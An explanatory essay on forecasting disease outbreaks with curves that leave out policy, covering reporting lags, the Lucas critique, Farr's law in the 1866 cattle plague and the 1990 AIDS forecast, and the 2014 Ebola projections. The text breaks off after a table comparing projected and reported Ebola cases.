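# Forecasting Outbreaks with Models That Leave Out Policy: When the Forecasts Hold and When They Break

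## What a curve fitted to case counts assumes about policy

Outbreak forecasts estimate how many people a disease will infect, hospitalize or kill over the coming days, weeks or months. Health agencies use them to order supplies, staff hospitals and decide whether to close schools. One forecasting method, with roots in the nineteenth century, needs only a record of past cases or deaths. The forecaster picks a mathematical curve, adjusts it to closely fit the counts so far, and extends it into the future. Such a curve is a *policy-agnostic fit* because it has no term for lockdowns, isolation of the sick, vaccination or the rules on who can get a test.

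A curve fitted to case counts reflects policy even if its equation has no term for it, because the speed at which cases rose depended on how people met, isolated and got tested. Extending the curve assumes the *status quo condition*, which is that control measures, behaviour and case reporting all continue as they were in the data. How much error this assumption causes depends mostly on the *horizon*, meaning how far the forecast extends beyond the last data point. The assumption is often harmless over a week, but over a month it can make a forecast wrong by a factor of ten or more.

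### From infection to case count

Nobody observes infections directly. An infected person has no symptoms for some days (the incubation period), then falls ill, may go to hospital and may be tested, and is counted if the test is positive. The *reporting lag* is the time between the infection and its appearance in the counts. For COVID-19 in early 2020, *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) gives a mean incubation period of 4.85 days and a mean time from first symptoms to hospital admission in the United Kingdom of 5.14 days. Britain was then testing mainly hospital patients, so an infection took about ten days on average, plus laboratory time, to appear in the counts.

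Case counts miss many infected people, but this matters less for a fitted curve if the share missed stays constant. If doctors catch one infection in ten throughout, the totals are ten times too low but rise by the same percentage each day as infections do. A change in that share can distort the curve. Suppose infections are flat and testing expands until it catches twice as large a share of them as it did a week earlier. Reported cases double in that week, and a curve fitted to them shows a growing epidemic even though infections have not risen. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, therefore treat case counts as a delayed, policy-dependent proxy for infections.

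### Growth rate, doubling time and reproduction number

The *growth rate*, r, is the proportional daily increase in cases, so r = 0.10 means roughly 10 per cent more new cases each day than the day before. The *doubling time*, the number of days cases take to double, is ln(2)/r, or 6.9 days at r = 0.10. A negative r means cases are declining, and at r = −0.05 they halve in about two weeks. Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed cases were doubling about every three days before European governments brought in strong measures in 2020.

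The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects, and R0 is its value before immunity or control measures. An epidemic with an R of 2 can be fast or slow, depending on how soon each person passes the infection on.

A small model ties r and R together and shows where control measures come in. The SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Let β be the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, which is the number of daily contacts times the chance that a contact transmits the disease. Let γ be the daily rate at which infectious people recover. While nearly everyone is still susceptible,

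r = β − γ and R0 = β/γ.

In *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) estimated β at 0.41 and γ at 0.12 for Germany in the first half of March 2020. That makes R0 about 3.4 and r about 0.29, a doubling time of under two and a half days. If everyone halved their contacts, β would drop to 0.205 and r to 0.085, which cuts the growth rate by more than two-thirds. The epidemic would still grow, doubling every eight days. Growth stops only when β falls to γ, which takes a cut in contacts of about 70 per cent.

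The growth rate r depends on both the biology of the disease and the habits of the people who carry it, and a curve fit gives only their combined effect. More early data will not separate the two, because any transmission rate β and recovery rate γ with the right difference will match the early counts. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) simulated SIR epidemics and found that observers learn the growth rate quickly, while R and the final size of the outbreak stay uncertain for much longer.

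### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen that accounts for all uncertainty, including uncertainty about what governments will do. A *conditional projection* is a statement of what would happen under named conditions, and a *scenario* is one set of those conditions, such as a given level of isolation. Ray (2021) makes the same distinction in *Predictive Modeling to Support Public Health*, and *SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes it as the difference between asking "what will happen?" and "what would happen if?"

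Forecasters usually give a range, called a *prediction interval*, as well as a single figure. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside these intervals. Over many forecasts, 95 per cent intervals should have coverage of about 95 per cent.

By these definitions, a policy-agnostic fit yields a projection conditional on current policy continuing, whatever its makers call it. Some modellers state this condition. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes four-week forecasts made each week through the autumn wave of 2020, a period that included a second national lockdown. Its model takes seven policy indicators as inputs. The paper treats future policy as unknown and holds all seven at their level in the week of each forecast, so readers can see what the forecasts assume about policy. A curve fitted only to case counts makes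 the same assumption, but it has no policy inputs to show it.

The alternative to curve fitting is a *mechanistic model*, which represents infection passing from person to person, as the SIR model does. *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compares the two. Its example of curve fitting is the first forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which matched a three-parameter function to cumulative deaths. Its mechanistic example is an Ohio State University model in which the virus moves through a network of contacts. The curve's parameters have no epidemiological meaning, so nobody can use them to work out what a mask rule would do. A mechanistic model can at least represent the rule as a change in β.

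Extending a fitted curve assumes that behaviour will not change. The comparison therefore seems too generous when it also credits curve fitting with an advantage, that the method cannot be distorted by a wrong theory of behaviour because it has none.

A mechanistic model does not guarantee a good forecast either. Both models in the Cleveland comparison missed the second American wave of 2020. Ray reports that in a large public collection of COVID-19 forecasts, the best model for cases was for a long time a statistical one and the best for deaths a mechanistic one. For plain forecasting, Ray does not consider either type better in advance. A modeller who holds β constant also makes the status quo assumption. The advantage of a mechanistic model is that the modeller can change β, which is why Ray favours such models for scenarios.

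### Two curves, and what early data leave out

The simplest curve that leaves out policy is the exponential. Let C be the cumulative number of cases and C′ its rate of increase. Then C′ = rC with r constant, so a total that starts at C0 cases reaches C0·exp(rt) after t days and never levels off.

The logistic curve does. Its equation is

C′ = rC(1 − C/K),

where K is the final size of the outbreak. The bracket works as a brake. When C is a hundredth of K it takes 1 per cent off the growth rate, when C is half of K it takes off 50 per cent, and as C approaches K growth stops. The solution, as *Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for community case transmission* (2020) sets it out, is C = K/(1 + A·exp(−rt)), with A = (K − C0)/C0. New cases per day peak at rK/4, on the day the total reaches K/2. More flexible relatives, such as the generalized-growth and Richards curves, add parameters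 for slower early growth or a lopsided peak.

If K is much larger than C0, the solution in the early days is approximately C0·exp(rt), which does not depend on K. Suppose two outbreaks start from 100 cases with r = 0.10, but one will reach a final size of 100,000 and the other a million. After twenty days the smaller outbreak has 734 cases and the larger has 738. Ordinary day-to-day noise in reporting is much larger than that four-case gap. Yet the first outbreak peaks on day 69 at 2,500 new cases a day, and the second on day 92 at 25,000.

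Software can return an estimate of K, the final size, even when the data are too limited to determine it. *Prediction of number of cases expected and estimation of the final size* (2020) fitted a logistic curve to India's counts up to 24 March 2020 and got a final size of 111,185. The paper warns that the fitting procedure depends heavily on the starting guesses for its parameters and may fail on small data sets. India announced its national lockdown that same day, with 434 confirmed cases, so the data could not reflect the lockdown's effect. *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) notes that even when a fit converges, logistic-type models tend to put the final size too low. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the estimate of K settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point, when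 much of what people wanted to forecast had already happened.

The first bend in the curve does not always show whether the measures in place will control an epidemic, as Spain's experience in March 2020 illustrates. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a mechanistic model with a confinement term to Spanish counts up to 29 March, two weeks into a strict lockdown, when the curve was visibly flattening. Their fit gave a 26 per cent chance that the measures would bring the epidemic under control and a 74 per cent chance that they would only slow it before it settled into new exponential growth. The government tightened the lockdown on 30 March and cases peaked around 18 April, so nobody can tell whether the original measures would have been enough. Better data would not have settled the question in advance, since the range of possible futures stayed wide even when they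 fitted the model to noiseless data that the same model had generated.

*Wrong but Useful* (Holmdahl and Buckee, 2020) points out that an epidemic can die away because it runs out of susceptible people or because something cuts transmission, such as a drop in contacts. After a drop in contacts, nearly everyone remains at risk, and the disease can spread again when contacts increase. A logistic curve bends the same way in either case. If a lockdown caused the bend, K is the size of the outbreak under that lockdown and no longer gives the final size once the lockdown ends.

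### How wrong, and how soon

The effect of a policy change on an extrapolated curve can be calculated exactly in the simplest setting. Suppose infections grow at rate r1 until the day of the forecast, when the government brings in a measure, and at rate r2 from then on. Each counted case appears exactly d days after infection, and c new cases are reported on the forecast day.

The forecaster extends the old trend, so the forecast for h days ahead is c·exp(r1·h).

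For the first d days, everyone added to the counts caught the disease before the measure. Reported cases therefore keep growing at r1 and reach c·exp(r1·d) on day d. After that they grow at r2, so for any h beyond d, the reported number is c·exp(r1·d + r2·(h − d)).

Dividing the forecast by the actual number removes c and leaves

forecast/actual = exp((r1 − r2)(h − d)).

The forecast is exactly right up to day d. After that, the error compounds daily at a rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates. If the government relaxes its measures, so that r2 is above r1, the forecast is too low.

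This example uses 1,000 new cases on the forecast day, r1 = 0.10, r2 = −0.05 and a lag of 10 days. The table columns headed "fixed lag" follow the formula.

| Days ahead | Forecast | Actual, fixed lag | Forecast ÷ actual | Actual, spread-out lag | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,014 | 2,014 | 1.0 | 1,761 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 4,055 | 2,226 | 1.8 | 1,822 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 8,166 | 1,568 | 5.2 | 1,421 | 5.7 |
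| 28 | 16,445 | 1,105 | 15 | 1,023 | 16 |

The method's forecasts are all correct at seven days, but with the same data the method is off by a factor of 15 at four weeks.

Real lags vary from person to person. Pellis and colleagues estimate standard deviations of 2.79 days for incubation and 4.20 days for the wait until hospital. If the two waits are independent, the total lag has a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of about 5. The right-hand columns use a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve for waiting times, with that mean and spread. Some people infected after the measure now appear in the counts within days, so the counts depart from the forecast gradually rather than abruptly on day 10. The forecast is already 14 per cent too high at one week, but by the fourth week the variation in lags makes little difference.

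Prediction intervals give little protection here. Suppose the forecaster has estimated r1 with a standard error of 0.01. A 95 per cent interval at 28 days, computed from that error alone, runs from about 9,500 to 28,500 daily cases, but the actual figure is near 1,100. The interval accounts for uncertainty about how fast cases were growing, but not about whether that growth rate would continue.

The pattern appeared in the spring of 2020. Britain asked people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March, but Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed cases kept growing at about 0.24 a day for another nine days, a roughly eightfold rise, before they left the old trend. Italy followed a similar course after it closed its schools nationwide on 5 March. Dehning and colleagues simulated the delay for Germany with a lag of 8.6 days, and even a 90 per cent cut in transmission had no visible effect until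 the lag had passed. With their growth rates, the formula implies that a two-week forecast made on the day of the measure would be about three times too high if transmission halved, and about seven times too high if it fell by 90 per cent.

If a measure comes m days after the forecast, the error starts on day m + d. If it came a week before the forecast and the counts do not yet show it, most of the grace period has already passed. Dehning and colleagues make this point about Germany in April 2020, when uncertainty about how far people had kept apart over the previous two weeks could have a major impact on case numbers in the next two. Refitting the curve each day corrects the error only slowly, because after the lag it still takes some days of new counts to make out a new slope. Dehning and colleagues put the whole delay between a change in transmission and its detection at almost two weeks.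 Deaths trail infections by longer than cases do, so a forecast of deaths can look sound for longer after the epidemic has turned.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had this argument in the 1970s. They used large statistical models of the economy both to predict the next few quarters and to compare policies, for instance by estimating how much unemployment would fall if a government accepted more inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model's success at prediction was no evidence that its policy comparisons were right.

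The models had the form y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)), where y is the state of the economy, x is the policy variables, θ is a set of parameters estimated from past data, and ε is random variation. To compare policies, economists varied x and held θ fixed. But θ summarises what households and firms decide to do, which depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes θ.

One of Lucas's examples is the trade-off between inflation and output. A firm sees its own price go up and cannot tell whether customers want more of its product or all prices are rising. While inflation stays around its usual average, an unexpected rise in prices leads firms to produce more, and the trade-off in the data is stable. If a government then permanently raises inflation to exploit this trade-off, firms come to expect the higher rate, the extra output vanishes, and the estimated relation no longer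 holds.

Lucas thought the effect of policy on a model's parameters, θ, was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, because θ mostly drifts slowly and forecasters keep re-estimating it. But some policies shift θ at once, and his example is a tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary. A stay-at-home order looks much more like the surcharge than like slow drift.

In an outbreak, y is the case count and θ is the growth rate. A policy-agnostic fit is in a weaker position than the models Lucas criticised because it has no policy term x, so θ absorbs both the direct effect of closing a school and people's own caution. Mechanistic models with a policy term face the critique in its original form. *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) applies it to lockdown rules that take effect when infections cross a threshold, arguing that a policymaker who ignores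 how people and firms change their own behaviour may choose a rule that leads to a much worse epidemic.

Could one not simply add a policy variable to the curve? Many economists did so in 2020, regressing the logarithm of confirmed cases on an indicator for lockdown, with adjustments for place and date. Bou Sleiman and Gauthier (2020), in *COVID-19*, call such regressions "agnostic reduced forms" and explain why they go wrong. In an SIR-type epidemic, new confirmed cases are a product:

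cases = tests × contacts × policy × infected × susceptible.

The regression includes the policy but omits the numbers of infected and susceptible people, which nobody observes. Both numbers depend on all past contacts, and therefore on the policy. The regression therefore attributes to the lockdown effects that come from the state of the epidemic, or the reverse. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

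Bou Sleiman and Gauthier simulated epidemics under ideal conditions and used the standard methods to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Testing was perfect, nothing spilled over between regions, and the policy cut the contact rate by exactly 20 per cent at a time unrelated to the state of the epidemic. The common regression designs still missed the true number of cases by 7 to 45 per cent in an average period. One alternative, which builds an artificial comparison region out of several real ones, missed by 344 per cent in one version, and another got the direction of the policy's effect wrong. They add that even an unbiased estimate would hold only for the period studied, because some of the infections a measure prevents early on are only postponed. Their simulations assume that the SIR model is roughly right. Someone who doubts that has less reason to worry about the size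 of the errors, but what would have happened without the policy is still unobserved.

### Fixed policy and policy that follows a rule

The status quo condition can be read strictly or loosely. Read strictly, it means that the measures in force on the forecast day stay unchanged up to the horizon. Read loosely, it means that policy and behavior respond to the outbreak as they did before. If the government has closed bars each time hospitals filled up, it will do so again, and people will grow careful and then careless much as they did last time. Measures can therefore change every week without breaking the looser condition.

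Lucas also proposed the looser reading, which treats policy as a rule, x = G(y, λ, η), where x is the policy, λ describes how the authorities respond to the current state y, and η is chance. Data gathered under one rule can support forecasts for as long as the rule lasts, but the forecasts become unreliable when λ changes.

Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2022), in *Current Implicit Policies May Not Eradicate COVID-19*, built an epidemic model on this idea. Each week the model multiplies the average number of infections per infected person by a factor ρ. If ρ is always 1, cases grow exponentially. If ρ is a constant below 1, cases follow the symmetrical bell curve of Farr's law, a nineteenth-century rule of thumb for epidemics. In their version, ρ falls when cases are high or rising quickly and recovers otherwise, and three numbers describe how strongly a population reacts. They estimated these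 numbers from the first 30 weeks of American data and then kept them fixed. The model's one-week-ahead predictions afterwards explained 94.9 per cent of the variation in case counts, against 94.2 per cent for the combined forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used.

That is impressive for three numbers, but it is a weak test of the looser condition, because the reporting lag protects almost any forecast one week ahead and the comparison used revised counts that forecasters did not have at the time. The long-run results and the differences between places are more informative. Under the estimated reactions, cases settle at a steady level above zero, whereas an exponential forecast would have them climb without limit. The reactions also differed enough between American states that one state's numbers could not predict another's cases.

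A long exponential forecast therefore assumes more than business as usual. The worked example reaches 16,445 cases a day by the fourth week only if officials and the public do nothing new while cases grow sixteenfold. That is an odd assumption where people have responded to rising cases before. The forecast may itself cause a response, if officials read it and act. A forecast that prompts the action that makes it wrong is a *self-defeating forecast*. It breaks the strict condition as soon as anyone acts on it, but it breaks the looser one only if people react more strongly to the published number than they would have to the cases alone.

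## Farr's law: the cattle plague of 1866 and AIDS in 1990

By late February 1866, nearly 18,000 British cattle a week were falling ill with rinderpest, a viral disease also called cattle plague. A member of Parliament had argued that the numbers would keep growing exponentially. William Farr, a physician who compiled death statistics at the General Register Office, answered in a letter that the epidemic would be large but would end in the coming months. Cases fell that spring and summer. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* (2024) calls Farr's letter probably the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic.

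### Farr's arithmetic

Farr compared the new cases in successive four-week periods. Each period had more than the one before, but the ratio of each period's cases to the previous period's was shrinking. If that ratio keeps shrinking, it will eventually drop below 1, and cases will begin to fall.

Farr had used a similar idea on smallpox deaths a quarter century earlier. A contemporary review of the *Second Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages* describes how he built a declining series by repeatedly multiplying a starting rate by a constant. He never published a full derivation. The epidemiologist John Brownlee worked out much of the mathematics after Farr's death, so the rule now called Farr's law is partly a reconstruction.

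Farr's law needs three counts to start. Suppose they are 100, 200 and 320. Dividing each count by the one before it gives ratios of 2 and 1.6, and dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.8. The law assumes that this last number stays constant. The next ratio is then 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, so the next count is 320 × 1.28, or about 410, and later counts are calculated the same way.

| Period | Ratio to previous period | New cases |
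|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 320 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 410 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 419 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 344 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 225 |

The result is a bell curve. On a logarithmic scale, each step up is smaller than the last by the same amount, so the logarithm of the counts follows a downward-opening parabola. Brownlee wrote the counts as exp(−At² + Bt + C), which is the normal curve. If the constant were 1, the ratio would stay at 2 and the growth would be exponential.

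A forecast made this way is very sensitive to the early counts. If the third count is one-eighth higher, 360 instead of 320, the constant becomes 0.9. The epidemic then peaks at about 1,400 cases in the eighth period, and its total size is about 10,700 instead of 2,200, about five times as large. Bolker, a modeller, points out in *Cumulative curves, Farr's law, and all that* (2022) that a method without a mechanism relies entirely on the shape of its curve once the exponential phase is over.

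### The slaughter law

The government changed its policy in the same month as Farr's forecast. Rinderpest had probably arrived with a cargo of cattle from the Baltic port of Revel, now Tallinn, and the first recorded case dates from 24 June 1865. As Hall recounts in *The Cattle Plague of 1865*, the government issued orders over the following months that made the outbreak worse. Inspectors could kill sick animals without paying for them, so owners hid the disease or sold their herds before reporting it. In November the government ended the slaughter policy and left local authorities to restrict cattle movements as each saw fit.

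The Act of February 1866 made the slaughter of diseased animals compulsory, allowed local authorities to kill animals that had been in contact with them, and paid the owners in every case. It also severely restricted the movement and import of cattle. Hall gives the official returns of new cases:

| Week ending (1866) | New cases |
|---|---|
| 23 February | 17,875 |
| 23 March | 9,388 |
| 20 April | 4,963 |
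| 22 June | 679 |
| 23 November | 8 |

Farr was right that cases would soon fall. In the report for 1865, the Medical Officer of Health for Hackney, in London, wrote that deaths had "almost precisely corresponded" with a curve Farr had calculated from the early deaths, and that he expected few more after June. The officer also argued that prompt slaughter with compensation would have kept the plague from spreading over England as it did.

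The decline does not confirm Farr's law, because a policy of killing infected animals would also be expected to cause a decline. A forecast can come true even if the model behind it is wrong. The politician's gloomier claim may also have been a fair projection of what would have happened without the Act, but nobody can check that.

Hall credits the Act, and *The Murrain Now Known As Rinderpest* likewise says the "stamping out" policy eradicated the disease within months. Santillana, Tuite and colleagues (2016), in *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model*, treat the episode as a successful projection without mentioning the Act.

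The best evidence for Farr is that he saw growth slowing in counts from before the Act could have had any effect. It is less clear how much growth had slowed, since Hall describes cases as almost doubling every four weeks until the new law. Something other than compulsory slaughter may already have been slowing the spread. By one contemporary estimate, the plague killed between half and two-thirds of the cattle in Cheshire, so the virus was probably running short of animals to infect in the worst districts. That shortage cannot explain a slowdown across the whole country, where about 7 per cent of cattle died.

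The shape of the decline supports the view that the Act brought cases down. Under Farr's law, cases should fall by a larger percentage each period. In Hall's figures they fell by 47 per cent in each of the two four-week periods after 23 February. From April to November they fell by somewhat more than half every four weeks, without the steady acceleration that a bell curve requires. This looks more like a switch from one growth rate to another, as one would expect from a sudden and lasting measure. However, five weekly returns are limited evidence, and they are too far apart to show exactly when cases began to fall.

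Up to February, the government had responded with eight months of weak and contradictory orders, and compulsory slaughter with compensation was a new kind of response. A fit to past counts therefore did not allow for it, even on the looser reading of the status quo condition, which assumes that governments always act against a plague this costly and that past counts already reflect some response. Farr did not rely on policy to explain the decline either. According to Santillana and colleagues, he expected epidemics to decline because fewer susceptible individuals remained, deaths thinned out the population, and the infection lost strength each time it passed from one body to another. The first two reasons are compatible with modern epidemiology, but the third is not.

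### Farr's law as a transmission model

Santillana and colleagues asked what would have to be true of transmission for Farr's law to hold. They started from an SIR model in discrete steps, where each step is one generation of infection, meaning the time from one person's infection to the infections that person causes. They then let the risk of infection fall by the same proportion in every generation. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, new cases follow

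I(t+1) = R0 · ρ^t · I(t),

where ρ is the risk in one generation relative to the one before. The ratio of one count to the last is therefore R0 in the first step, R0·ρ in the next and R0·ρ² in the one after. Each ratio is ρ times its predecessor, which is Farr's law with ρ as the constant. (Santillana and colleagues define their own constant, K, by comparing ratios two steps apart, so their K is ρ².) The table above describes an epidemic with an R0 of 2 in which something cuts transmission by a fifth every generation.

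Farr's law does make an assumption about control, because it has transmission falling by the same proportion in every period until the epidemic ends, whether through policy, caution or immunity. If measures and behaviour stayed fixed, cases would instead grow exponentially until susceptible people ran short. Assuming a steady decline may be reasonable when a health service is steadily getting organized, but it poorly describes legislation that takes effect in a single month, and it doesn't allow for measures that lapse.

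The equivalence also fails when a large share of the susceptible population has been infected. In simulations by Santillana and colleagues, the two curves then diverge.

Because K does not depend on R0, Santillana and colleagues conclude that the course of an epidemic depends more on control and changing behaviour than on the nature of the disease. That seems too strong. K sets how quickly growth slows, but the peak also depends on how fast cases grow at the start. If K stays at 0.8 but the first ratio is 3 instead of 2, the epidemic in the table peaks at about 2,600 cases instead of 419.

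They also tried the rule on real data from the West African Ebola epidemic and the 2014–15 chikungunya epidemic in the Americas. Estimates of K from any four successive counts fluctuated, probably because reporting did too, but their geometric mean over each whole epidemic was sensible. A bell curve fitted to the first wave of chikungunya would not have predicted a second, but K jumped to well above 1 when one seemed to be starting, and the paper suggests that such a jump might serve as a warning.

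### The AIDS forecast of 1990

In 1990 the epidemiologists Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied Farr's law to AIDS in the United States. They used the annual counts of reported cases, which rose from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. The six counts closely fitted a normal curve that peaked in late 1988 and fell to a low point by the mid-1990s, with a total of about 200,000 cases. Bregman and Langmuir expected a low level of endemic cases to continue after that. The journal's editor defended publishing the paper by saying that the old method might be right and only time would tell.

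Their forecasts were 21,978 new cases in 1988, 21,604 in 1989 and 18,363 in 1990. The ratios of each year's cases to the previous year's are 1.14, 0.98 and 0.85, and each ratio is 0.865 times the one before. Continuing this pattern gives about 900 cases in 1995.

The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that collects AIDS case reports, received more than 40,000 in 1990, over twice the forecast. The running total passed 200,000 before the end of 1991 and 500,000 in 1995.

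Part of the gap arose because the CDC changed its definition of AIDS. It broadened the definition in 1987, near the end of the data in the fit, and again in 1993, when it added people with HIV whose immune cell counts were very low. Reports roughly doubled in 1993 as a result. The 1987 change could explain the whole gap in 1990 only if it accounted for more than half of the reports in 1990 and the epidemic was shrinking. But a CDC report of November 1990, which Silver summarized in *Articles Alert*, found that new cases were still increasing, slowly among gay men and faster among people who injected drugs and babies infected around birth.

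Treatment does not explain the error either. The drug AZT, which reached patients in 1987, could delay the onset of AIDS in people with HIV, but that would have pushed the counts below the forecast. Combination therapy sharply reduced new AIDS cases, but only from 1996.

The differences between groups matter more. The rate of new infections among gay men had fallen greatly from about 1983–85, and this partly explains the slowdown in national counts during the 1980s. Applying Farr's law to the national total treats all the groups as one epidemic, so a slowdown in the largest group led to a forecast that the epidemic would soon decline and end in every group.

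Adding a second epidemic to the series in the table shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a second group has 10 cases when the first has 100. Its cases also double in the next period, but its constant is 0.9 instead of 0.8. The combined counts for the first four periods are 110, 220, 356 and 468, which fit Farr's law almost perfectly with a constant of about 0.81. The law then predicts about 9 cases in the eleventh period, but the actual count is 94. Nearly all of those cases are in the second group, which was too small at the start to affect the fit much.

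Without treatment, HIV takes around ten years on average to cause AIDS, so most people who fell ill in 1990 had caught the virus long before 1987. New prevention measures could therefore hardly have affected a three-year forecast. The forecast still failed, because AIDS cases were never going to follow a bell curve. This shows that a fitted curve can be wrong even when policy changes have little effect on the outcome.

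The long delay also makes a better method possible. Back-calculation, which *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* describes, computes AIDS cases in year t as

A(t) = ∫ H(t − x) · I(x) dx,

where H is the number of infections in an earlier year and I(x) is the share of infected people who fall ill x years after infection. People who already have the virus but are not yet ill therefore enter the forecast, whereas a curve fitted to AIDS cases leaves them out. The method had its own troubles. The CDC's first projections were too high, and it lowered them over four rounds towards the reported numbers as estimates of infections and incubation improved.

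Farr's law came back into use in the spring of 2020. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* traces the symmetric death curve in the IHME's first COVID-19 forecasts back to it. Pacheco-Barrios, Cardenas-Rojas and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law*, applied the ratios directly to counts from 210 countries up to 10 April. They acknowledge that the law takes no account of public health interventions. They also cite the AIDS forecast as a success, saying that the predicted rapid decline took place, but it did not in the years the forecast covered. Their own forecasts had mixed results. They expected the outbreak to end on 30 April in Taiwan, 15 May in Argentina and 30 May in the United States. On 10 June, Taiwan reported no new cases, Argentina reported 1,226 and rising, and the United States reported 20,852.

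## Ebola in West Africa, 2014: projections that assumed no change in control

An Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013 and had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following May. In September 2014, with cases rising in all three countries, two groups of modellers projected how far it would go if control did not improve. Unlike Farr's forecast of 1866 and the AIDS forecast of 1990, these projections stated their condition about policy, and people have argued ever since about how well that defends the figures.

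Ebola virus spreads mainly through the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. No vaccine was ready in 2014, so health workers fought the disease by isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely.

### How the two groups made their projections

*Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2014), published on 23 September, estimated R in each country from the weekly number of new cases and the serial interval, which is the time between one patient's first symptoms and those of a person they infect. The serial interval averaged 15.3 days. To project future cases, the team took the average R from 28 July to 7 September and assumed it would stay the same until 2 November. A constant R produces exponential growth, so this amounts to extending an exponential curve.

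The projection was 5,740 confirmed and probable cases in Guinea, 9,890 in Liberia and 5,000 in Sierra Leone, just over 20,000 in all. It was conditional on "no change in the control measures for this epidemic", as written in the abstract. The team also described the figures more as a guide to likely trends than as precise predictions.

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, released the projection of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the same day. Their spreadsheet model, EbolaResponse, is mechanistic. It sorts infectious patients by how well they are isolated and gives each setting its own risk. Over six infectious days, a patient in a hospital or Ebola treatment unit infects 0.12 people on average. A patient isolated at home or in the community, with a safe burial if they die, infects 0.18. A patient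 at home without effective isolation infects 1.8. If a is the share of patients in treatment units and b the share isolated elsewhere, then

R = 0.12a + 0.18b + 1.8(1 − a − b).

With the August shares for Liberia, 10 per cent in treatment units and 8 per cent isolated elsewhere, R is about 1.5.

Meltzer and colleagues fitted these values by adjusting the shares, the risks and a number of imported cases until the model's totals matched the reported ones by eye. The model gave 1,552 cases in Liberia by late August, against 1,550 reported. But other combinations could have matched as well, and the team had little outside evidence to choose between them. The estimates they list of how many people an unisolated patient infected in earlier outbreaks range from 0.1 in Uganda to 1.8 in Congo.

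With control left unchanged, the model projected about 8,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. The January figure was projected "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", such as a notable drop in unsafe burials.

The famous figure of 1.4 million is the 550,000 multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. In Meltzer and colleagues' model, Ebola patients were using 143 hospital beds in Liberia on 28 August, while experts put the number at about 320. The team took the gap as a sign of unreported cases and settled on a factor of 2.5, which it also applied to Sierra Leone. It acknowledged that the expert figure might leave out patients whom full units had turned away, and that the factor could change over time.

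Nearly all of the 1.4 million projected cases would have been in Liberia, because the projection for Sierra Leone grew much more slowly. Ebola would therefore have infected close to a third of Liberia's 4.3 million people. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate, but 20 January was almost five months after their last data.

They also projected the effect of better isolation. If the share of patients isolated rose in steps to 70 per cent by late December, the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January. In their example, 25 per cent of patients are in treatment units and 45 per cent are isolated elsewhere. This gives an R of 0.65, and cases then fall about as fast as they had grown. By the same formula, R reaches 1 when about half of patients are isolated, so cases would stop growing well before the share reached 70 per cent.

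The model projected more cases when the response started later. If the share of patients in treatment units began to rise on 23 September and reached 70 per cent three months later, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178. With a start on 22 November, new cases passed 10,000 a day and were still rising when the projection ended. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the measures they had promised.

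### Projected and reported cases

The reported cases for early November come from *Epidemiological update* (2014) by ECDC, the European Union's disease agency, and those for 27 December come from CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). CDC's projection for 31 October comes from *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015).

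| Projection | Country | Date | Projected | Reported | Projected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Guinea | 2 Nov | 5,740 | 1,731 | 3.3 |
| WHO | Liberia | 2 Nov | 9,890 | 6,525 | 1.5 |
| WHO | Sierra Leone | 2 Nov | 5,000 | 4,759 | 1.05 |
| CDC | Liberia | 9 Sept | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.1 |
| CDC | Liberia | 31 Oct | 23,000 | 6,525 | 3.5 |
| CDC | Liberia | 27 Dec | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
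| CDC | Sierra Leone | 13 Sept | 1,505 | 1,620 | 0.93 |
| CDC | Sierra Leone | 27 Dec | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.81 |

The three countries together had reported about 13,000 cases by 2 November, the date by which the WHO team had projected 20,000. They passed 20,000 only in late December, about eight weeks late. The table makes the projection look slightly more accurate than it was, because ECDC's counts include suspected cases, which the projection left out, and most of the 3,792 older cases that a review of patient databases had added in October.

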